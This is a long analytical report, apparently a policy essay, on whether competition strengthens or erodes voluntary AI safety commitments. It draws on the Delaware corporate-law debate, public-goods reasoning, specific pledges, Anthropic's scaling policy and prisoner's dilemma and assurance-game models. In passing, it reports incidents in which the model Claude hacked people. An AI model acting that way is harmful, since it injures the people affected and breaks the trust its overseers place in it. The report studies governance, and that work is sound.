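# Race to the Top or Race to the Bottom in Voluntary AI Commitments

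## What voluntary AI commitments are, and what the two races mean

A voluntary AI commitment, or pledge, is a public promise about artificial intelligence that a company or state makes without being legally required to. Breaking it carries no legal penalty of its own. Since 2023 such promises have made up a large part of AI policy. Companies have pledged to test models for dangerous abilities before release, guard them against theft and publish what they learn. Governments have pledged to work out together which risks are intolerable. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with the help of more than 100 experts, found that most AI risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started writing some of the practices into law.

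People disagree about how competition affects these promises. The developers sell similar products to the same customers and hire from the same small pool of researchers, so each watches the others closely. Some think this produces a race to the top, in which each developer gains by matching or exceeding the stricter standards of others. Others think it produces a race to the bottom, in which each gains by being laxer than the others, so standards fall.

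### A promise without a penalty

A commitment is voluntary when no law requires it, so the same undertaking can be a pledge in one place and a legal duty in another. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on which model capabilities count as dangerous and what the company will do when they appear. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026), California's Senate Bill 53 has since January 2026 required every large frontier developer (a company that trains models at or near the most capable level of the time) to publish such a framework and follow it. A company covered by both the pledge and the law would break its promise and California law if it abandoned its framework today.

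A technical standard specifies how to do something, and anyone may follow it without making a promise. China's GB/T 45654-2025, for instance, is a recommended standard with testing criteria for generative AI across 31 categories of risk. Pledges often draw on standards. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), for example, companies agreed to join a forum for adopting shared standards, such as the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST.

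Treaties bind states under international law. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, describes the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights as the first legally binding treaty of its kind, but notes that it lacks strong mechanisms for reporting and enforcement. A binding treaty may therefore receive less scrutiny than a pledge with no legal force.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI falls between a voluntary commitment and a legal requirement. No company has to sign it, but signatories can use it to show that they meet binding duties in the EU's AI Act. Companies that don't sign must show this by other means.

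Without a penalty, a company can fall short in several ways. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists them: a company can decline to sign, sign and do nothing, do part of what it promised, or act in ways that outsiders cannot check. The paper also describes advantages of voluntary commitments, which let companies try different methods and use one approach across countries with different legal systems.

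It also matters who makes the commitment. A company that writes its own safety framework can change it alone. METR, an organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities, lists twelve companies with such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), including Anthropic, OpenAI and South Korea's Naver. Companies that make a commitment together share one text, which has to be acceptable to the least willing of them. The White House and Seoul pledges are joint commitments, as are the safety commitments that seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance.

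Groups of states also make pledges. At Seoul, 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. In February 2026, 88 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, adopted a nonbinding declaration in New Delhi, as Nolan (2026) reported in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*. Because companies own most of the models in question, a government can keep a promise about how developers behave only by persuading them or by legislating. A coalition is a group of states or companies, smaller than the whole field, that adopts common commitments by region or by theme.

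### Delaware and the two races

The phrases "race to the top" and "race to the bottom" come from a debate about American company law. A US company can get its charter, the legal document that creates it, from any state, wherever it does business. That state's law then governs relations between the company's managers and shareholders. Charters bring in fees and taxes, so states have a reason to compete for them. As early as 1933, Justice Louis Brandeis complained in a Supreme Court dissent that states were competing by making their laws laxer.

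William Cary, a Columbia law professor and former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, gave the complaint its modern form in a 1974 *Yale Law Journal* article, *Federalism and Corporate Law*. He argued that Delaware had attracted the largest companies by loosening the duties managers owe to shareholders, and that other states then had to loosen theirs or lose charters. He called this a "race for the bottom" and proposed federal minimum standards that no state could undercut.

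Ralph Winter, then at Yale, replied in 1977 that Cary had left out the investors. If managers choose a state whose law lets them enrich themselves, investors will pay less for the shares. Capital then costs the company more, and the company becomes an easier takeover target. By this argument, a state that wants charters has to offer law that investors like, so competition improves the law. By 1989 Winter was writing of a "race for the top". The evidence never settled the matter. Robert Daines found in 2001 that Delaware companies were worth more than similar companies elsewhere, but Guhan Subramanian found in 2004 that the premium had since disappeared.

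Cary and Winter agreed that the states were competing, but disagreed about whether the people harmed by lax rules could see the laxity and penalize somebody for it. The same question is central for AI. Customers, staff, investors or officials would have to notice a weak safety practice and care enough to act on it, and the people a dangerous model might harm may not belong to any of these groups. Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, made this complaint in September 2026, blaming race dynamics for unsafe decisions by frontier developers "whose costs are borne by the American people" (quoted in Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

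"Race to the top" later took on a second sense, the upward copying of strict rules. In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect", in which strict car emission rules in one large market spread to others. Csernatoni discusses the European equivalent, the "Brussels effect", a term from the trade scholar Anu Bradford. In both cases the strict standard is a law that a manufacturer must meet to sell in a rich market. A pledge doesn't control market access, so it can raise standards only through competitive emulation, which means copying a rival's standard to avoid losing reputation, customers, staff or political goodwill. Csernatoni also applies the older phrase "race to the bottom" to AI, fearing that the pursuit of technological superiority will crowd out ethics.

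### Why safety invites free riding

Economists call something a public good when nobody can keep others from enjoying it and one person's enjoyment leaves no less for others. Clean air is the usual example. Much of AI safety fits this description. If a developer holds back a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, everyone is safer, including rivals who held back nothing, but only that developer bears the burden of the delay. Those rivals are free riding, which means they benefit from others' restraint without exercising any themselves.

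Suppose ten similar developers can each take a precaution that loses its user 3 but spares every one of the ten, including the user, harm worth 1. A developer that acts alone loses 3 to gain 1, so it does nothing. If all ten act, each gains 10 and loses 3, for a net gain of 7. But a developer that quietly drops out while the other nine continue gains 9 and loses nothing, so it does better than if it had stayed in.

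Now suppose four of the ten form a coalition. Each member gives up 3 and gains 4, so the coalition is worth forming even though the six outsiders also gain 4 and give up nothing. But it is fragile, because any member that leaves saves 3 and loses only 1.

The two races come in once restraint also affects business. Write *n* for the number of developers, *b* for the total benefit of the precaution to all of them and *c* for its cost. Let *r* be the private reward for being seen to take it, in customers, recruits or goodwill, and *d* the business that a developer loses to laxer rivals meanwhile. A developer takes the precaution on its own account when

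*b*/*n* + *r* > *c* + *d*.

With the numbers above, *r* has to exceed *d* by more than 2, but both change. As more rivals adopt the precaution, the last firm without it faces more pressure to explain why, so *r* increases and standards can rise. If rivals skip the precaution and ship sooner, *d* increases, and the careful firm is under pressure to skip it too.

The arithmetic assumes that each developer's care adds separately to total safety, which may be wrong for the worst risks. If one reckless release could cause the disaster whatever everybody else did, restraint by nine developers out of ten would do very little to prevent it, and restraint by a coalition of four would do even less. Economists call this a weakest-link good. By contrast, some safety measures mostly benefit the developer that takes them. A developer is the first to suffer if someone steals its unreleased model weights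 (the numbers that make up a trained model), so it would have reason to guard them without any pledge.

### The main instruments

The table lists the six agreements that matter most in the rest of this report. Monitoring means any arrangement for following up on a promise. Verification is a narrower term for a check, by someone other than the promiser, on whether the promiser kept the promise.

| Instrument | Date | Parties | Core promise | Monitoring |
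|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | 7 companies at first, 16 by July 2024 | Eight promises on testing, security and public trust | None |
| G7 Hiroshima code | October 2023 | G7 governments, for any organisation to endorse | Assess risks, secure models, be transparent | None at launch; voluntary reports through the OECD since 2025 |
| Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments | May 2024 | 16 companies at first, more by February 2025 | Publish a safety framework; stop if risks stay above its thresholds | The companies' own public reports |
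| EU general-purpose AI code | July 2025 | Model providers that choose to sign | Safety framework before a model reaches the market; prompt incident reports | European Commission, under the AI Act |
| New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments | February 2026 | Global frontier developers and Indian firms | Publish anonymised usage findings; test models in neglected languages | None announced |
| White House accord | September 2026 | President Trump and leaders of 6 companies | Internal controls and a team to check them, an outside auditor, a board committee | The auditors, with no penalties |

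Some of these commitments are barely comparable. The Hiroshima code is guidance, and the European Commission's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Advanced AI Systems* (2023) invites universities and civil society as well as companies to endorse it. The New Delhi promises hardly address dangerous capabilities. The 2026 accord comes closest to outside verification, but NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that it leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will apply.

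The 2023 White House pledge contains eight promises. Companies agreed to "red-team" their models, which means having insiders and outsiders attack them to find weaknesses, with attention to biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, models copying themselves, and bias. They also agreed to work toward sharing information about risks with one another and with governments, to invest in protecting unreleased model weights, and to reward outsiders who report flaws. They would develop watermarks or similar marks of origin for AI-generated sound and images, and publish reports on what each significant new model can and cannot do. Finally, they agreed to prioritize research on societal risks and to build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer.

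In July 2023, the promises about particular models covered only those more powerful than any then released, so a company could match the leader without having to test its model. By September, when eight more companies joined, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead covered models more powerful than the signatory's own best. This included a trailing company's next advance, but not a new model that only matched its previous best. The companies also intended the commitments to last only until regulation covered substantially the same issues. As Wang and colleagues observe, public reporting is the only one of the eight promises that commits a company to publishing evidence, so a company could in principle keep the others without anyone outside knowing.

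The Seoul pledge, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces in full, repeats the White House list and adds commitments that depend on a model's risks. The first signatories included companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates as well as the United States. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France in February 2025. They also promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds above which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and say what they would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, they would not "develop or deploy a model or system at all". This last promise is a pause commitment. The remaining promises concern accountability inside the company and openness to outsiders.

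This is a stronger promise than anything in the White House text, but the companies kept considerable discretion over it. Each sets its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". It may withhold commercially sensitive information if disclosure would do disproportionate harm. It must explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in checking its framework, so it can comply by saying that they don't. It may also change its approach over time if it publicly explains why.

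Four questions divide people who expect these pledges to raise standards from people who expect them to erode. The first is whether companies keep their word, which is hard to establish when most of the pledges do not require them to provide evidence that they have. The second is whether companies that watch their rivals closely will copy their safeguards or their shortcuts. The third is whether small groups do better than the whole field, since they agree more easily but leave more outsiders free to ride. The last is whether a pledge can bind at all without law behind it. President Trump's answer on the day of the 2026 accord was that the companies would be "policing each other", as Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

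## The case that leaders raise standards across the industry

Optimists about pledges think a leading company can raise the private reward for taking a precaution (*r*) above the business lost to laxer rivals (*d*) across the whole industry. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, have made the fullest version of this argument.

### Anthropic's theory of change

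Anthropic published its first safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted of if-then promises, such as that if a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to apply stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and theft of its weights. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level. The policy spelled out levels 2 and 3 but left level 4 and above mostly undefined, because the company couldn't yet say what models several generations away would need.

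When Anthropic released the third version of its policy in February 2026, it described what it had hoped the original would do (Anthropic, 2026). It hoped the policy would be a "forcing function" inside the company, so that staff would treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model and build them sooner. It also hoped to start a race to the top, in which competitors would adopt similar policies that might later become industry standards or laws. Anthropic expected the thresholds to produce agreement about risk, because when a model crossed one, the company would add the safeguards and show its evidence to other developers and governments. It expected that no company could manage some later safeguards alone, such as stopping misuse by hostile states, and hoped governments would be ready to help by then.

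Two and a half years on, Anthropic judged that the first two hopes had largely come true. It had developed better classifiers, which screen requests and answers for dangerous content, to meet level 3, and had applied that level's safeguards since May 2025 at what it called reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Agreement about risk mostly failed to appear. Anthropic's models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. An extensive laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and stronger models become available before such trials end. Governments moved slowly and prioritized competitiveness. Anthropic concluded that it might be unable to meet the highest levels alone. It quoted the think tank RAND, whose researchers describe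 the top standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible".

Anthropic was assessing its own influence here. It reported its failures, which makes the rest easier to believe, but it is poorly placed to know why other companies acted as they did. Dubach points out in *Two Anthropics* that shared regulatory pressure could also explain why the frameworks look alike. The timing partly supports him. Google DeepMind published its framework in May 2024, eight months after Anthropic's and in the same month that sixteen companies promised governments at Seoul to write one. But OpenAI's came earlier, so the Seoul pledge can't explain that framework. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long LessWrong essay, calls the company's strategy deeply flawed but grants that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices compared with what they would have done otherwise.

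### How copying could work

The simplest way a leader can raise standards is to show rivals that a safeguard is commercially practical. Before anyone has tried filtering biological questions, a company can say that doing so would ruin its product, and outsiders can't easily contradict it. That excuse became weaker once Anthropic had run its classifiers on commercial models, and Anthropic says some other companies have since built similar ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that when a company publishes a technical safety method, others can adopt it without having to invent it themselves.

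A leader can also discourage rivals from making a commitment by abandoning its own. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in the 2026 revision, and one executive's reasons included competitors "blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A rival considering a similar promise could reasonably conclude that it would be too hard to keep.

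Amodei puts most weight on recruitment. He writes that Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, many of whom joined because of some responsible practice the company was known for. When a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice decided it. He says that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This is a plausible way for a careful policy to benefit the company that adopts it, because researchers are scarce, they understand the risks better than customers do, and a company notices quickly when it loses one.

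However, Amodei doesn't name a practice that spread like this or a company that copied one. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, sees another weakness. He notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that people who want a job at Anthropic have to fit its culture, so they have a reason to praise whatever it values. Other companies may then get a false impression of what recruits care about. He still thinks the effects are usually good.

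Amodei says customers and the media sometimes have a similar influence. Customers are probably the weaker influence when it comes to the worst risks. A business may well pay for a model that keeps its data private, because it suffers if the data leaks. A filter against bioweapons protects people other than the buyer, and it occasionally gets in the way of legitimate biologists. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei has said biologists joke about how strict Anthropic's filters are and competitors sometimes use the filters as a selling point against the company. With those buyers, taking the precaution puts a company at a disadvantage.

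Companies also dislike looking worse than a rival, and in September 2026 this seems to have quickly led OpenAI to match a promise by Anthropic. Amodei had called for developers to give independent evaluators the same access as employees, and he committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that he agreed about pacing the frontier and that OpenAI would take on such evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. No law required either promise. The White House accord then recommended similar steps for the industry. By December, however, Mowshowitz wrote, both companies were letting evaluators in but not giving them the full access employees have, partly to protect intellectual property.

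A published framework can also give lawmakers a draft. Legislators often don't know which tests or safeguards are feasible, and a framework shows them what at least one developer already does. Anthropic credits voluntary policies like its own with informing state laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice. A careful company has a commercial reason to welcome such laws, because if a rule binds every developer, none can win business by ignoring it, so *d* disappears.

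### Vogel's California effect

Vogel's *Trading Up* (1995) built a theory of international regulation on much the same incentive, in response to environmentalists who feared that free trade would force countries to weaken their rules. In *Dynamics of Regulatory Change* (2002), Vogel and Kagan argue that when a large, rich market adopts a strict rule, foreign manufacturers have to meet it to sell there. Once they have redesigned their products, they want their own government to adopt the same rule, because they would rather make one version than two and because the rule would handicap domestic competitors that don't export and haven't adapted. The exporters therefore lobby for it, often alongside environmental groups. Vogel and Kagan compare this alliance to the one between Baptists and bootleggers, who both benefited from bans on alcohol sales, for very different reasons. In one of Vogel's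 examples, German carmakers that already built low-emission cars for the American market supported tighter limits in Europe.

A little arithmetic shows when a manufacturer prefers one version. Suppose it sells *q* units, a share *s* of them in the strict market, and the strict rule adds *k* to the cost of each unit. If it builds everything to the strict standard, it spends *k*(1 − *s*)*q* on units that didn't need it. If it keeps a second, laxer version, it pays a fixed cost *F* for the extra production line. It will sell the strict version everywhere when

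*k*(1 − *s*)*q* < *F*.

Suppose a carmaker sells a million cars, half of them in a market with strict standards, and meeting those standards adds $100 to the cost of each car. Building every car to the strict standard would waste $50 million on the other half. If a second production line would cost $80 million, the carmaker would rather make one version.

There is decent evidence that leaders raise standards in the car industry. Perkins and Neumayer (2012), in *Does the 'California effect' operate across borders?*, found that developing countries which exported more cars and parts to places with strict emission limits tended to have stricter limits themselves. More broadly, Vogel and Kagan report that most scholars had found little support for a race to the bottom among governments. Studies of environmental rules had found that the rules did little to change where companies located, partly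 because compliance was fairly cheap. That finding may not carry over to AI. Adding a filter might be cheap, but a developer that delays a new model by several months can lose its lead.

A voluntary AI pledge meets only some of the conditions for the California effect. The market for AI is large, but a country with a large market spreads strict rules only if it prefers them, as the political scientist Miles Kahler pointed out in discussing Vogel's model. He noted that in finance and telecommunications, a rich country such as the United States may prefer looser rules and export those. Anthropic says that policy has recently shifted toward AI competitiveness and economic growth, and that discussion of safety has made little headway at the US federal level.

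A pledge also doesn't control market access, but a large buyer could create similar pressure by requiring a particular safeguard in its contracts. The buyer would then act as a small market with strict rules, and *s* in the formula would be the share of sales to buyers who require the safeguard.

The cost of offering two versions depends on the safeguard. Training a frontier model costs so much that a developer will want to do it only once, so any precautions taken during training reach every customer. This is the closest AI comes to the single production line. But a classifier is separate from the model, so a developer can switch it off for one customer and keep it on for another, and *F* is small. Anthropic has already treated customers differently by giving a few partners working on cyber defence access to its powerful Mythos class of models months before everyone else.

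Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet legal requirements, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz complains that this amounts to one document for the law and another that the company means seriously. If developers can satisfy a strict jurisdiction with a separate document, they have less reason to want its rules adopted elsewhere.

### Amodei's answer to Nathan Calvin

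In October 2026 Amodei had to defend the strategy in public after somebody leaked a draft AI bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. The bill would have overridden significant parts of state AI law. On October 19 Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote on X that Anthropic still hadn't engaged with the heart of the issue in its response to the backlash. Amodei replied there two days later in a long post, which *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces along with a list of Calvin's criticisms.

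Calvin had listed nine things Anthropic had done within the past year. Four concerned speed: the company had assembled a team to design its own chips, signed computing deals worth $500 billion, and spent heavily on computing to accelerate its research, and its model Claude now led 26% of its AI development tasks. Calvin also objected that the revised scaling policy no longer committed Anthropic to slow down or stop on its own, and that the compliance framework had no binding provisions about models used inside the company. The other three complaints were about its public conduct: the draft bill, a remark that "you can't do safety from second place", and a letter to Congress, which Anthropic later walked back, blaming misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude hacked people.

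Amodei answered that the four items about speed were ordinary business and predated his call to pace the frontier. He defended the changes to the frameworks, saying Anthropic needed flexibility, and conceded that it could have handled the other three matters better. His main point was that Calvin was often criticising the consequences of a theory the company had held for years. He wrote that by showing that a company can build AI responsibly, "we can raise the bar for the entire industry".

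He added that the strategy's forces are "hugely more effective" if the company practising it is at the frontier. Constantin's report overstates this as a claim that the strategy only works there. In his November essay he wrote explicitly that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. His weaker claim leaves open how much speed the strategy requires. A developer could accept second place, lose some influence over its rivals, and put less pressure on everybody to hurry.

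Amodei then listed nine steps of his own, which he said had cost Anthropic commercially and far outweighed Calvin's list:

- It helped to pass California's safety law, SB 53, and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed.
- It put very strict biological safeguards on its models, having seen and blocked possible attempts to use them for bioweapons.
- It held back the Mythos models, which it first had in February, until June, when stronger cyber safeguards were ready.
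- It published a policy essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*.
- It clashed with the US Department of War.
- It supported export controls.
- It refused to sell to companies under Chinese control.
- It published extensive reports on its models and their risks.
- It made a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund.

The Mythos delay is the most telling of these, because Amodei can say roughly what Anthropic gave up, a "significant chunk" of a lead of only several months. But partners used the models throughout the delay, and by October Anthropic said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot to take the nine steps and doesn't consider any of them a scheme. But he thinks other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act in several cases, including in ways that outsiders couldn't see.

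Sacrifices of this kind are good evidence that Anthropic is sincere, but weaker evidence that it raises other companies' standards. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI has stopped supporting export controls while Anthropic continues to. Rivals used the biological filters against Anthropic in sales pitches, although some built filters too. SB 53 constrains other developers, but it is a law, not a voluntary commitment. The practice of publishing risk reports may have spread further, since Mowshowitz has found revealing ones from OpenAI and occasionally from Google, though that alone doesn't show who copied whom. Amodei chose and weighed these examples himself, and he didn't say what result would have convinced him that the strategy had failed.

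### The price of staying in front

Amodei writes that a leading company pulls others upward with more force, but he acknowledges that being ahead also accelerates the field. *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, an early essay on the company's plans, argues that if Anthropic's work brings very powerful AI forward by some amount, its safety progress and its influence on other companies have to bring a solution to the safety problem forward by more. For example, if competition from Anthropic makes dangerous capabilities arrive a year sooner, adequate safeguards have to arrive more than a year sooner, or the world loses preparation time. Nobody has measured either quantity, so optimists and pessimists can reach opposite conclusions about the same company.

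Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first large stage of training a model, decided in September 2026 that the overall effect was negative. He resigned and said on X that neither company was acting responsibly. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He wrote that many people at OpenAI hadn't taken in what was at stake, while people at Anthropic had but believed "no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves", as quoted in Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives*.

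Coxon didn't claim that the safety work was fake, but he thought it was inadequate given the pressure around it, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was right about the danger and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

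Coxon and Amodei give different accounts of why Anthropic competes. In a November essay, Amodei wrote that the race to the top means setting an example and letting recruits, customers and publicity push rivals to follow, not "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". Yet in the same essay he rules out a pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first. That is a reason to hurry whatever example the company sets. If it is the main reason for Anthropic's speed, improvements in rivals' safety policies are a side benefit and can't fully justify that speed.

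In October, Yoshua Bengio, the deep learning pioneer who leads the International AI Safety Report, published an open letter to researchers at the frontier developers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He wrote that American companies say China can't be allowed to develop advanced AI first, and that each company also believes it must beat the others because only it will use the technology morally. Bengio rejected both reasons, saying that no company and neither country was prepared to build AI safely.

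He granted that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders do, a real reason to stay. But in his view the companies' safety efforts weren't slowing the race enough, and sometimes conflicted with making the next model easier to ship. Bengio has an interest as well, since his letter asks readers to consider work like that of LawZero, the nonprofit he founded to build safer AI. In November he told CBS News, in *We're racing towards huge dangers*, that researchers who care about humanity and democracy should reconsider what they are doing. By then Anthropic had become the first AI lab to go public, which gave it new shareholders to satisfy.

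The letter bears directly on Amodei's recruitment argument, which is that careful researchers should choose the most careful company so that its rivals feel the loss. Those researchers also help the company build stronger models, so its competitors have to keep up with its models as well as its safety policies. For this reason, Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic induces other companies to race on capabilities and safety at once. He thinks this is a bad trade because he considers Anthropic's idea of the "top" woefully inadequate. Someone who believed that Anthropic's safeguards were nearly sufficient could agree that it drives both races and still think the trade a good one.

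If safety-minded staff all followed Bengio's advice, the developers would have fewer people inside who could insist on a safeguard, but also a strong reason to win such people back. It is hard to guess which effect would be larger. Benton's departure from Anthropic suggests a middle course. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) shares Coxon's fears and believes that competition pushes every frontier developer to underinvest in safety. He was moving to METR, which tests models, to show that independent checks on the companies are possible and so change their incentives. Like Amodei, he would be relying on example, but METR doesn't have to build a frontier model to set one.

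## The case that competition weakens pledges

Bengio complains that each frontier developer races because it believes the others will. Game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, can make this complaint precise and help show when competition ruins a pledge.

### A promise between two rivals

Suppose two similar developers have each promised to take a costly precaution, such as finishing a set of safety tests before releasing a model. Each then decides privately whether to be careful or lax. If both are careful, each gets a payoff of 3, counting both money and safety. If both are lax, each gets 1. If only one is lax, it wins the customers and gets 5, while the careful one gets 0.

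Two competing developers face a prisoner's dilemma. If one is careful, the other gets 5 by being lax and 3 by being careful. If one is lax, the other gets 1 by being lax and 0 by being careful. Each does better by being lax whatever the other does, so both are lax and get 1, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both were careful. Promising to be careful doesn't change this, because there is no penalty for breaking the promise.

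Developers release new models every few months, however, so a developer that cheats now will face the same rival again. Suppose the game repeats with no fixed end and that each developer stays careful until it notices the other cheating. From then on, both are lax. Let *δ* (delta), a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer gives to the next round compared with this one. If *δ* is 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round is worth 9 today. Let *k* be the number of rounds before the rival notices the cheating.

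A developer that keeps its promise gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3/(1 − *δ*) in total. A cheat gets 5 for *k* rounds and 1 in every round after that, which is worth (5 − 4*δ*ᵏ)/(1 − *δ*). Keeping the promise pays at least as well when

*δ*ᵏ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

*δ* has to be at least 0.50 if the rival notices after one round, 0.71 if it takes two, and 0.84 if it takes four. In each case, a developer has to care at least half as much about the day of discovery as about today.

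Quicker detection therefore helps sustain a pledge in the same way as more patience, and it is easier to arrange. A developer with a *δ* of 0.9 will keep its promise if its rival would notice cheating within six rounds. If it also thinks there is a 10% chance in each round that somebody wins the race outright and the game stops, its effective *δ* falls to 0.81, and it will keep its promise only if the rival would notice within three. People who expect AI to become decisive soon have the least reason to fear being caught later, so a pledge about the most powerful models may be weakest when those models are close to being built.

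The punishment is also odd for a safety pledge, because a developer punishes a rival's cheating by dropping its own precautions, which harms the public as well as the rival. A company that believes in its precautions may refuse to do that, in which case its rival has less to lose by cheating than the formula implies.

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, argues that repetition won't sustain cooperation on AI. He points out that the standard results require patient players, endless repetition and actions that everyone can observe perfectly, and he thinks AI development doesn't meet these conditions. The calculation above suggests that observation need not be perfect, because patient developers can tolerate some delay in detecting cheating. But he is right that they can't tolerate cheating that is never detected, because *k* is then infinite and no *δ* below 1 is high enough.

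### When each would rather match the other

In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer breaks its pledge even when it is sure its rival will keep its own. This changes if laxity is dangerous enough to the developer itself. Suppose the payoffs are as follows.

| What the two developers do | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 3 each | 4 each |
| Both lax | 1 each | 2 each |
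| One lax, one careful | 5 for the lax one, 0 for the careful one | 3 for the lax one, 0 for the careful one |

In the assurance game, a developer facing a careful rival gets 4 if it is careful and only 3 if it is lax, so a developer that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat. Against a lax rival, a careful developer still gets 0 and a lax one gets 2. Each developer does best by matching the other. If *p* is the probability that the rival will be careful, the expected payoff is 4*p* for being careful and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) for being lax. Being careful is the better choice when *p* is greater than 2/3.

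A pledge can work in this game without any penalty, because it only has to persuade each developer that the other will probably keep its word. But if a rumour lowers *p* from 0.7 to 0.6, both developers become lax, even if both had intended to be careful. The confidence required in each rival also rises with the number of rivals. If one lax rival is enough to spoil the outcome and rivals decide independently, a developer with nine rivals needs to believe that each has about a 0.96 probability of being careful.

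Much of the disagreement about AI pledges is over which of these games the developers are playing. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written when all three were at OpenAI, lists five things that help companies cooperate. One is trust, which corresponds to *p*. The other four correspond to the payoffs: a large shared gain if everyone cooperates, a large shared loss if nobody does, little harm to a company that cooperates alone, and little advantage for one that cheats alone. The last is probably the most important. If the lone cheat's payoff in the prisoner's dilemma falls from 5 to 2, the game becomes an assurance game. The recruits and customers in Amodei's theory would have this effect if they punished a lax company hard enough, but pessimists think the lone cheat's payoff hardly changes.

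The chief executives' remarks don't show whether their companies are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In January 2026, an interviewer at Davos asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too, and he said "I think so." Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) take the exchange as a sign that each company would slow down if its rivals did. That would fit an assurance game, but the remarks also fit a prisoner's dilemma, in which players prefer mutual care to mutual laxity and would welcome an enforced agreement. To tell the games apart, we would need to know whether a company would hold back if its rivals were holding back and it could secretly go ahead.

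Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out when the game changes from one kind to the other. In their model, two companies choose how fast to advance, while society's ability to keep AI safe improves at a slower, constant speed *g*, measured as a fraction of full racing speed. Whenever the leading company is ahead of that safety level, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profit rises with its own progress at a rate *α* and falls with its rival's progress at a smaller rate *β*.

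Suppose the risk of disaster per unit of time, *λ*, is constant whenever the leader is beyond the safe level. If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the companies can't hold each other to a safe pace indefinitely. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, racing regardless of the rival is no longer stable. Between these limits, both racing and restraint are stable, and each company's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, for example, the limits are 0.5 and 1.

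The limits differ because a company's progress is worth less to it when its rival advances too. If both race, much of each company's gain cancels out, so even a moderate risk makes it better for both to slow down. But a company that slows down while its rival races loses the full value of its own progress, which is worthwhile only if the risk is high.

A pledge would be easier to keep if the companies believed AI was very dangerous, even though people who believe this tend to be gloomy about pledges. But the danger has to threaten the companies themselves. If a model helps someone make a fake video of a candidate or attack a hospital's computers, the developer may lose little, and the harm to others does not turn a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game.

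### Racing to the Precipice

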